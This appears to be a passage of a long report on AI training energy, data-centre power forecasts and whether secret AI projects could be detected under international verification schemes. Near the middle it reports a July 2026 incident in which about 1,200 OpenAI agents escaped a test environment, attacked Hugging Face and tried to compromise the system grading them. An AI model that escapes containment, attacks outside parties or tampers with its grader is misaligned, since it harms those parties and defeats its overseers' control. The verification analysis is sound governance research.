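Once a model is trained, though, its energy use comes much closer to a person's. The model in the earlier example uses 10¹¹ parameters per token and writes a million tokens to do an hour and a half of programming. At Grok 4's training efficiency, this would take about 120 watt-hours. In the same time, a programmer's brain would use 30 watt-hours, and the whole body, at around 100 watts, would use 150. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so the model could use several times more energy than this estimate.

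### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's parent company SpaceX, is second with 946 MW. Their order is uncertain, because about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Cooling and power conversion add perhaps 20%, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,200 MW. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. At full power, New Carlisle could use as much energy in about ten days as Grok 4's final training run used in total.

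Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing has therefore grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so each watt does about 43% more computing every year. This is close to the 40% yearly efficiency gain that *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reports for the most widely used AI chips. The paper reports a 26% gain for a broader set of chips.

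### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI forecasts the power of the largest training run with a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

In recent years, power has grown by a factor of about 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.3, a year. GPT-4 trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and Grok 3 on one with a peak of around 150 MW. For the years to 2030, the white paper assumes that runs lengthen more slowly, by 10–20% a year, and that efficiency improves by 33–52% a year. Under these assumptions, power grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, and the largest run draws 4 to 16 GW in 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives up to 8 GW. Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, gives 10 GW if trends continue.

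The power forecast can be checked against the feasible run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP described earlier. That run needs 400 times Grok 4's compute, which would take 124,000 GWh with the same chips. The white paper's efficiency gains would reduce that to between 19,000 and 34,000 GWh, less than 1% of the electricity the United States uses in a year. Spread over 200 days, this averages 4 to 7 GW, in the lower half of the forecast range.

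Estimates for all data centres are harder to reconcile. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that they will use 945 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of GWh) in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That is an average of about 108 GW worldwide for every kind of computing. But on Ostrovsky's extrapolation, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030. Even if they used only 70% of that on average, they would need more than the entire increase the agency expects worldwide. The agency's forecast may be too low, since AI's capacity has grown very quickly, to about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. EPRI expects data centres to use 9–17% of American electricity in 2030, compared with 4–5% now, according to a 2026 study reported by the trade site Energy Central.

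### Could the larger estimates ever be affordable?

Some of the training requirements in earlier sections are so large that they would use more energy than the world produces. Sharma puts the world's total energy use at about 620 × 10¹⁸ joules a year. At Grok 4's efficiency, the requirements come to:

| Estimate | Training FLOP | Equivalent in world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, short horizon | 10³¹ | 13 days |
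| Direct Approach, central values | 10³⁴ | 36 years |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 110 years |
| Davidson, AGI | 10³⁶ | 3,600 years |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 360,000 years |

These figures assume the algorithms of 2020 to 2023. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a run in 2030 that met Cotra's medium-horizon estimate would take 50 to 90 TWh, about two and a half times as much as the feasible run. If their efficiency improves by 30% a year instead, the run would take as much energy as the whole world now uses in one to two years. Both figures include better chips, which make much less difference.

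### Power, chips or money?

PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's earlier view that companies could probably get enough chips and capital but might run short of power. Ostrovsky is more optimistic, mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At 8 to 20 cents per kWh, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million. For the feasible 2030 run, electricity would cost roughly $1.5 billion to $7 billion, while the cluster itself might cost $200 billion. So a company that can pay for the chips can also pay well above the normal price for power.

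xAI avoided waiting for the grid by using gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so a 10 GW run would probably have to use several sites joined by fibre-optic cable. Google has already trained models across data centres in different cities, though on a much smaller scale. Data centres could also reduce their use when demand on the grid peaks. Cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way could free 76 GW of capacity, but Ostrovsky acknowledges that the technical problems are significant.

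Chips seem to be the tightest limit in late 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported that demand for them still exceeded supply. Power affects where companies build and how soon sites open, but so far companies have kept adding capacity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and 0.8 GW by November.

By 2030, money is more likely than power to be the limit. The cost of the largest clusters has been roughly doubling each year, and investors will have to decide whether the results justify hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a judgement about markets, though, and a local power shortage could still delay a particular run. The EPRI forecast doesn't model supply limits in detail, and according to the white paper, it isn't clear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030.

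### Would superintelligence need more power than a country has?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that it would need far more. Their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, called this a hard limit. The published version says only that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current kinds of computer. They propose the formula:

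power needed = brain's power × f × G × s

Here f is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain, G is the number of people the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them. They get f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail:

1. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kW.
2. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 GW.
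3. They set the brain's power at 12 watts and calculate that the simulation needs 9 × 10⁸ times as much.
4. The computer took more than eight hours to simulate one second, about 30,000 times too slow. Multiplying by 30,000 gives f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

The estimate sets s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. On that assumption, a machine that surpassed one person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that surpassed all eight billion people together would need eight billion times as much.

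The third step contains a mistake. Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, so all the later results are four times too high. The brain's efficiency also doesn't affect the answer, because the calculation divides by 12 watts to find f and then multiplies by 12 watts again. The answer is therefore the power of a Blue Brain simulation, scaled up.

The argument therefore depends on whether a thinking machine has to do as much computing as that simulation. At full speed, the simulation would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. That is within the range for emulating a brain in detail, but 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they think it must do as much computation as the brain, because even a single neuron does complicated processing that simple models leave out.

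They concede that dropping the precise biology might reduce the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would ease the problem without solving it. By their own figures, however, the power needed to surpass one person would then be 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, which is less than American capacity. Correcting their division error lowers it to about a fifth of that capacity. Either figure contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions lead to orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial nation has.

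At Carlsmith's central estimate and Grok 4's efficiency, running one brain's worth of computing takes about 2.2 kW, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Running a hundred thousand brains' worth would take 220 MW, about a fifth of New Carlisle's power. Matching everyone on Earth with a threefold margin would take 54 trillion watts, more than twice the world's total energy use. But a machine could be far more capable than any person or research institute without matching all the thinking that eight billion people do.

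Sharma reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He assumes that hardware does 10¹² FLOP per joule and a brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If the world put all its energy into computing, it could run the equivalent of about two billion brains. He warns that this is a rough comparison and doesn't mean that the same amount of silicon would produce two billion minds.

Stiefel and Coggan's energy figures depend on the assumption that everything in the Blue Brain simulation is necessary for thought, and Stiefel and Coggan give little reason to believe it. Nobody can yet refute the figures by pointing to a human-level machine, and Stiefel and Coggan don't accept success at narrower tasks, such as writing text, as evidence.

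### How efficient could computers become?

Computers could become much more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. The last two rows of this table are based on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's training, including cooling | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, top of Carlsmith's range | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
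| Landauer limit with current multiplier designs | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Landauer limit if each FLOP erased one bit | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |

If efficiency keeps improving by 26–40% a year, computers would match Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain in 14 to 20 years. They would reach the lower of the two Landauer limits, about a million times more efficient than Grok 4's hardware, in roughly 40 to 60 years. EPRI expects theoretical limits to have no effect for at least another decade.

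Engineering problems may slow progress much sooner. Some sources of improvement can't continue for long. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers might double efficiency, but developers can repeat that step only a few times before the numbers become too imprecise. The main AI chips use about 40% of a data centre's power, so eliminating the power used by everything else would cut consumption only by a factor of 2.5. Optical connections could move data with much less energy, but Stiefel and Coggan point out that the arithmetic would be no more efficient.

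A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards because it doesn't erase information, could in theory go below Landauer's limit. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that one could work at the speeds AI would need.

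## Could the work be done in secret?

Outsiders are most likely to notice a secret AI project by its chips or its power supply, so the chance of hiding one depends on how much computing it needs. In 100 days, an H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number of chips for a run of that length is therefore

chips ≈ training FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹)

At 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling, this gives:

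| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for a brain-like method | 2 × 10²² | 6 | 8 kW |
| One human lifetime, Cotra's figure | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | 8 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Half the largest run feasible by 2030 | 10²⁹ | 29 million | 40 GW |

With the more efficient chips that EPRI expects by 2030, the run in the last row would draw 4 to 7 GW.

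The table covers only final training runs. The three companies that Denain and Wu studied spent 4 to 10 times as much on all their research compute as on final runs, so a project that has to find its own method needs more chips, more time or both.

### Who could get that many chips?

A large state could fit a run the size of Grok 4's into the data centres it already has. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article about Chinese companies' use of foreign chips, gives 56 GW as the expected American data centre capacity at the end of 2026. The 200 MW needed for Grok 4 is less than half a percent of that. The article also estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad, a third of the compute they can use to train their most advanced models. This rented compute is eight times what a run of Grok 4's size needs. A run of 10²⁹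 FLOP on H100s would take over 70% of American capacity, and other data centre users would notice.

The largest companies are in a similar position. OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run on 145,000 chips would use less than a tenth of it and would not require a new building. For a state or a large company, hiding what a well-known data centre is doing may therefore matter more than hiding a data centre.

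A start-up or a rich individual could afford a run at Cotra's lifetime figure, but not one the size of Grok 4's. At $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run would cost about $1.4 million, using 290 H100s for 100 days, and the larger about $700 million, using 145,000 for the same time.

An AI system acting on its own could use only the chips it gained access to. The closest real case is the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They were trying to compromise the system that was grading them, not to train a new model. Even generously assuming that each agent had its own H100 for 100 days, together they could have done about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. On scale alone, an AI system with that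 much compute could train a human-level successor only if this took far less compute than present methods do.

### What would give an undeclared data centre away?

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. A 200 MW site needs rows of large cooling units and usually a dedicated grid connection or an on-site power plant. Satellites can photograph all of these, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. A 0.4 MW site uses as much electricity as about 330 American homes, which is normal for an office building or a small factory.

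Outside analysts track large commercial sites. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimates the compute that the five largest developers use, including what they rent from others. These examples are good evidence that outsiders can follow big projects, but the owners of these sites weren't trying to hide them.

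Verification specialists are more cautious about sites that someone wants to hide. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and proposed six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle show by itself whether a state was keeping to an agreement. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to these six. Harack, Trager and colleagues take a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think that one state can learn about the broad shape of another's activities, such as how much it is investing in chips or power, without its cooperation, but can learn little about what the computers are doing.

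Three of the six layers depend on people. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear:

- Programmes for whistleblowers are simple and have precedents, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.
- Interviews with staff depend on whether people can lie without the interviewer noticing.
- Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, but third parties find it hard to confirm what they report.

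Larger projects are harder to keep secret. A 200 MW site needs builders, electricians, chip suppliers and a large technical staff, any of whom might talk. Six chips fit in an office, and one person could look after them.

### How good are the sales records?

Sales records may miss many chips, even though they ought to be among the most reliable clues because chips are expensive and only a few companies make the best ones. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China by the end of 2025. Even the lower figure exceeds the 145,000 H100s in the table, although the chips are of different types. The width of the range shows how little outsiders know about where the chips went.

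The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was a major Nvidia customer. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* reports an allegation that a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed's network helped move $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, perhaps 240,000 of them, into China. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* cites a Bloomberg report that the sales figures Nvidia gave the US government left out about 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed. If all 50,000 were H100s, they could do a third of Grok 4's training run in 100 days. Nobody has proved the allegations. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

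A visit to a data centre can show whether a buyer has installed its chips, which sales records can't. VietNamNet's *11 ngày 'điên rồ' của CEO Nvidia Jensen Huang* reports that American officials found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging at Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, and that the United States and Singapore then opened investigations. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in VOA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*, says that investigators should be able to trace large chip deals through financial records even where no written contract exists. That is plausible for deals worth billions, but 290 chips would cost only about $9 million at the price per chip that the Megaspeed allegation implies, and a sum that size is much less conspicuous.

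Finished models may also contain evidence of which chips were used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that a model's starting parameters follow a pattern that depends on the type of chip, and that traces of the pattern survive training. He says he found signs of banned chips in models from four Chinese laboratories. If he is right, the method would be a useful check on companies that publish their models' parameters, but it can't reveal a project that publishes nothing.

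This record shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can go missing under present controls, and that officials may take a year or more to find out. It doesn't prove that an international agreement would fail. American officials were enforcing export rules without any general right to inspect Chinese data centres, and an agreement could give inspectors that right.

An American rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk considers the rule a landmark but doubts that the government will enforce it strictly. In 100 days, 760 H100s could do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training any large model now on the market in that time would therefore take more chips than the threshold, but a run at Cotra's lifetime figure would not.

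### Why track chips instead of buildings?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on the chips themselves instead of trying to find secret data centres. Both work at MIRI, the nonprofit whose estimate of algorithmic progress appeared earlier. They give four reasons:

- As methods improve, many data centres will be able to train one model together, so no single site has to be large.
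- Secret data centres may be hard to detect.
- An agreement would regulate AI activities, and chips are closer to those activities than buildings are.
- Few companies make advanced chips, which makes the supply easier to monitor.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but the state has to let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the time each answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. That would be less intrusive, but it probably requires chips that are harder to tamper with than existing ones. Either method requires inspectors to know about every chip that leaves the factory.

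Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because several sites might train one model together. An international agreement that MIRI's researchers proposed in 2025 would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored site. In 100 days, 16 H100s do about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, and they would need five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore make sense if human-level AI takes at least a human lifetime's worth of compute, but it would be too high if Byrnes is right, because his method would need only six chips for 100 days.

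Inspectors would also miss some chips. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows the number. In 100 days, 10,000 of them could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost as much as it took to train Llama 3. In the same time, 500,000 could do more than three times as much as it took to train Grok 4.

A hidden stock of chips also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after about two and a half years 10,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. If efficiency rose by 30% a year, reaching that point would take ten years. But chips wear out, and an agreement that restricted research might slow the improvement in algorithms.

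*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to a pause while the amount of compute in the world keeps growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumed work would catch up with the most advanced existing models, and the less time the other country would have to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. The exact numbers depend on the settings he chose, but the paper makes a sound argument that monitoring that is good enough at the start of a pause may not be good enough two years later.

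### What could inspectors verify with a state's help?

In a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues are fairly optimistic about agreements in which both sides cooperate. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that inspectors must still check.

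Under these assumptions, they judge that states could verify an agreement to pool AI resources today. States couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose monitoring equipment in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test a claim about a model without revealing the model. Even after five years, they judge that states could verify rules for AI-controlled weapons only to a limited extent.

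The report cites nuclear arms control as an encouraging precedent. Better ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War gave governments more options, and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty that banned the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues think that AI agreements resembling older ones, such as those on civilian nuclear energy, would be about as easy to verify. But inspectors can't tell what a chip computed last week by looking at it, the way they can count missiles. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that states have little experience of proving what rules a computation follows, and that this is an important difference.

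In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could let states and companies prove they are following rules without revealing their secrets. Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to get around the hardware-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. They limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would include GPT-4's training run but not a run at Cotra's lifetime figure.

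### Can an inspector tell practice from ordinary service?

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules based on training compute currently rely on companies' own reports, because there is no technical means of verifying training.

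Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because a model that practises by attempting tasks spends much of its time writing, just as it does when it answers customers. Writing the attempts takes about a quarter of the computing, and probably a larger share of the chips' time. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that training and other AI work are hard to tell apart by watching a chip, since both consist of basic arithmetic. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that if developers get more of their results from inference, a limit on training compute will cover less of what makes a system capable.

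The simplest thing to verify is that the chips are off. *notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that an inspector can visit a huge data centre and see whether it is using a huge amount of power and cooling. But nobody can use chips that are off, so most proposals would let companies keep serving existing models. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to require companies to use all their compute for inference. Inspectors would need a way to recognise training to enforce that.

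A power meter might help detect secret training. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power use is less regular when chips serve customers, because requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for finding the training rhythm with a meter outside the chips, tested on synthetic data because real measurements from data centres weren't available. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements, but from a single H200 chip.

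The rhythm comes from many chips updating one model, so inspectors can learn little from it about whether a model is writing text for a customer or for practice. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to classify work by its power use if a state is determined to deceive inspectors, but easier if inspectors can temporarily see the code.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could therefore rule out a very large joint run without seeing any code or knowing what each group was doing. But a single group of 128 H100s could still do 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than GPT-3's training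 took. Inspectors also couldn't tell from the slow link what anyone later does with the text.

Inspectors could instead ask for records and check a sample. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes equipment that could quickly be added to existing data centres. It would record the data passing between machines, and a trusted computer would repeat randomly chosen pieces of work to see whether the results match the owner's account. If a share q of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

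1 − (1 − q)^n

Checking a sample of records can detect large violations with little effort, but small ones take far more work. If 1% of the records are false, and repeating the work always exposes a false record, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. A group of 290 chips is only 0.017% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. If that share of records were false, 300 checks would find a false one only 5% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 17,600 checks.

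A temporary solution may be enough for governments. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes measures that would let data centres keep running models but would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. The post's guess is that developers would need at least a year to adapt their methods, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Including the year or so it might take to put the measures in place, governments would have roughly two years to develop something better.

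### Counting every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, take a different approach, which doesn't depend on telling training from inference. In November 2026 they proposed a system of accounts that classifies computing by its purpose. A company that had promised to slow down could use it to show how much of its compute still went towards making AI more capable. The system has four steps:

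1. The company logs all its computing in GPU-hours. Each entry records details such as who ran the work, on what type of chip, with which model and data, and whether any of the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the work into what improves capabilities and what doesn't. It also estimates how much of its compute is idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
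4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Under this system, practice attempts count as internal inference, and the company has to say whether they serve capabilities research. It labels answers to customers separately if it later trains on them. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, while a company that is slowing down uses 20% for capabilities and 51% to serve customers.

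Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even then, but nobody has yet tested this on a company that was trying to deceive its auditors. They also admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. An experiment on making a model more reliable might count as safety work or as an improvement to the product. Executives might lie, staff might deceive their managers, and people might classify doubtful cases in the company's favour without quite lying. Dean and Larsen therefore want false reports to carry legal liability.

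If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, the method would work well for its purpose, because a fall from 66% to 20% would be unmistakable. But for a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 6% is about 100,000 chips, enough to do 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 70% of Grok 4's training run. The audits could therefore show that a company had moved most of its compute away from research, but not that it had stopped training large models.

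The MIRI working paper casts doubt on checks of totals alone, such as the ratio of training to inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues for evidence that can identify each pass through a model. This would give much more certainty than a company's accounts, but it requires equipment that data centres don't yet have. Dean and Larsen's accounts are less exact, but a company could start keeping them much sooner, which is a good reason to do so.

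### What if the missing piece is an idea?

If a new idea made it possible to train human-level AI with little computing power, most of these checks would miss the work behind it. Coming up with an idea requires no chips, and the early experiments to test it may need very few. The NanoGPT contest, for example, runs on eight H100s, half of MIRI's proposed limit. According to research that MIRI's team cites, about two-thirds of the recent algorithmic improvements in one sample took less computing power than 16 H100s to develop.

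*The Closing Window* (2026), by researchers at MIRI, considers a version of their proposed agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute and also restricts research that would undermine the ban, such as work on more capable AI or on training across many sites. Under the original proposal, developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP, along with the code. Inspectors could then see whether someone was testing a new method at a larger scale, as promising ideas often require. But Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10²² FLOP is only twice the reporting threshold, and inspectors couldn't enforce the rule on chips they don't know about.

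Inspectors would have to watch people to verify limits on research itself. MIRI's team suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. It also suggests that only a few hundred researchers may be critical to progress at the frontier, which would make the job manageable. But auditing research would be harder than inspecting a nuclear plant, because nuclear inspectors know which materials and machines to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise an important idea before anyone had shown that it worked. MIRI's researchers haven't yet settled on a definition of the research they would restrict. If the missing idea comes from neuroscience, as Byrnes expects, the person who finds it may not work at an AI company.

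Harack and colleagues expect rules about hardware to stay relevant however AI methods change, because AI can run only on computers, and specialised chips run it far better than other chips do. That reasoning holds for systems that need many chips, but the rules would be little help if someone could train a human-level AI on six, since inspectors can't track every set of six.

Greenblatt's argument about first versions is more reassuring. If the first system to use a new method needed 10²⁷ FLOP, a 100-day run would take 290,000 H100s and 400 MW. A state or a very large company might fit that into existing data centres, but a small group couldn't. But this protection would be temporary. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. At that rate, matching the first system in 100 days would take fewer than 500 chips seven years later, and inspectors would have to keep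 lowering their limits to cover such runs.

If Byrnes is right that even the first human-level AI would need only a handful of chips, inspectors would have almost no chance of finding a secret project from its hardware. The current protection is that nobody knows the method. If somebody published it, thousands of groups would already have enough chips to try it.
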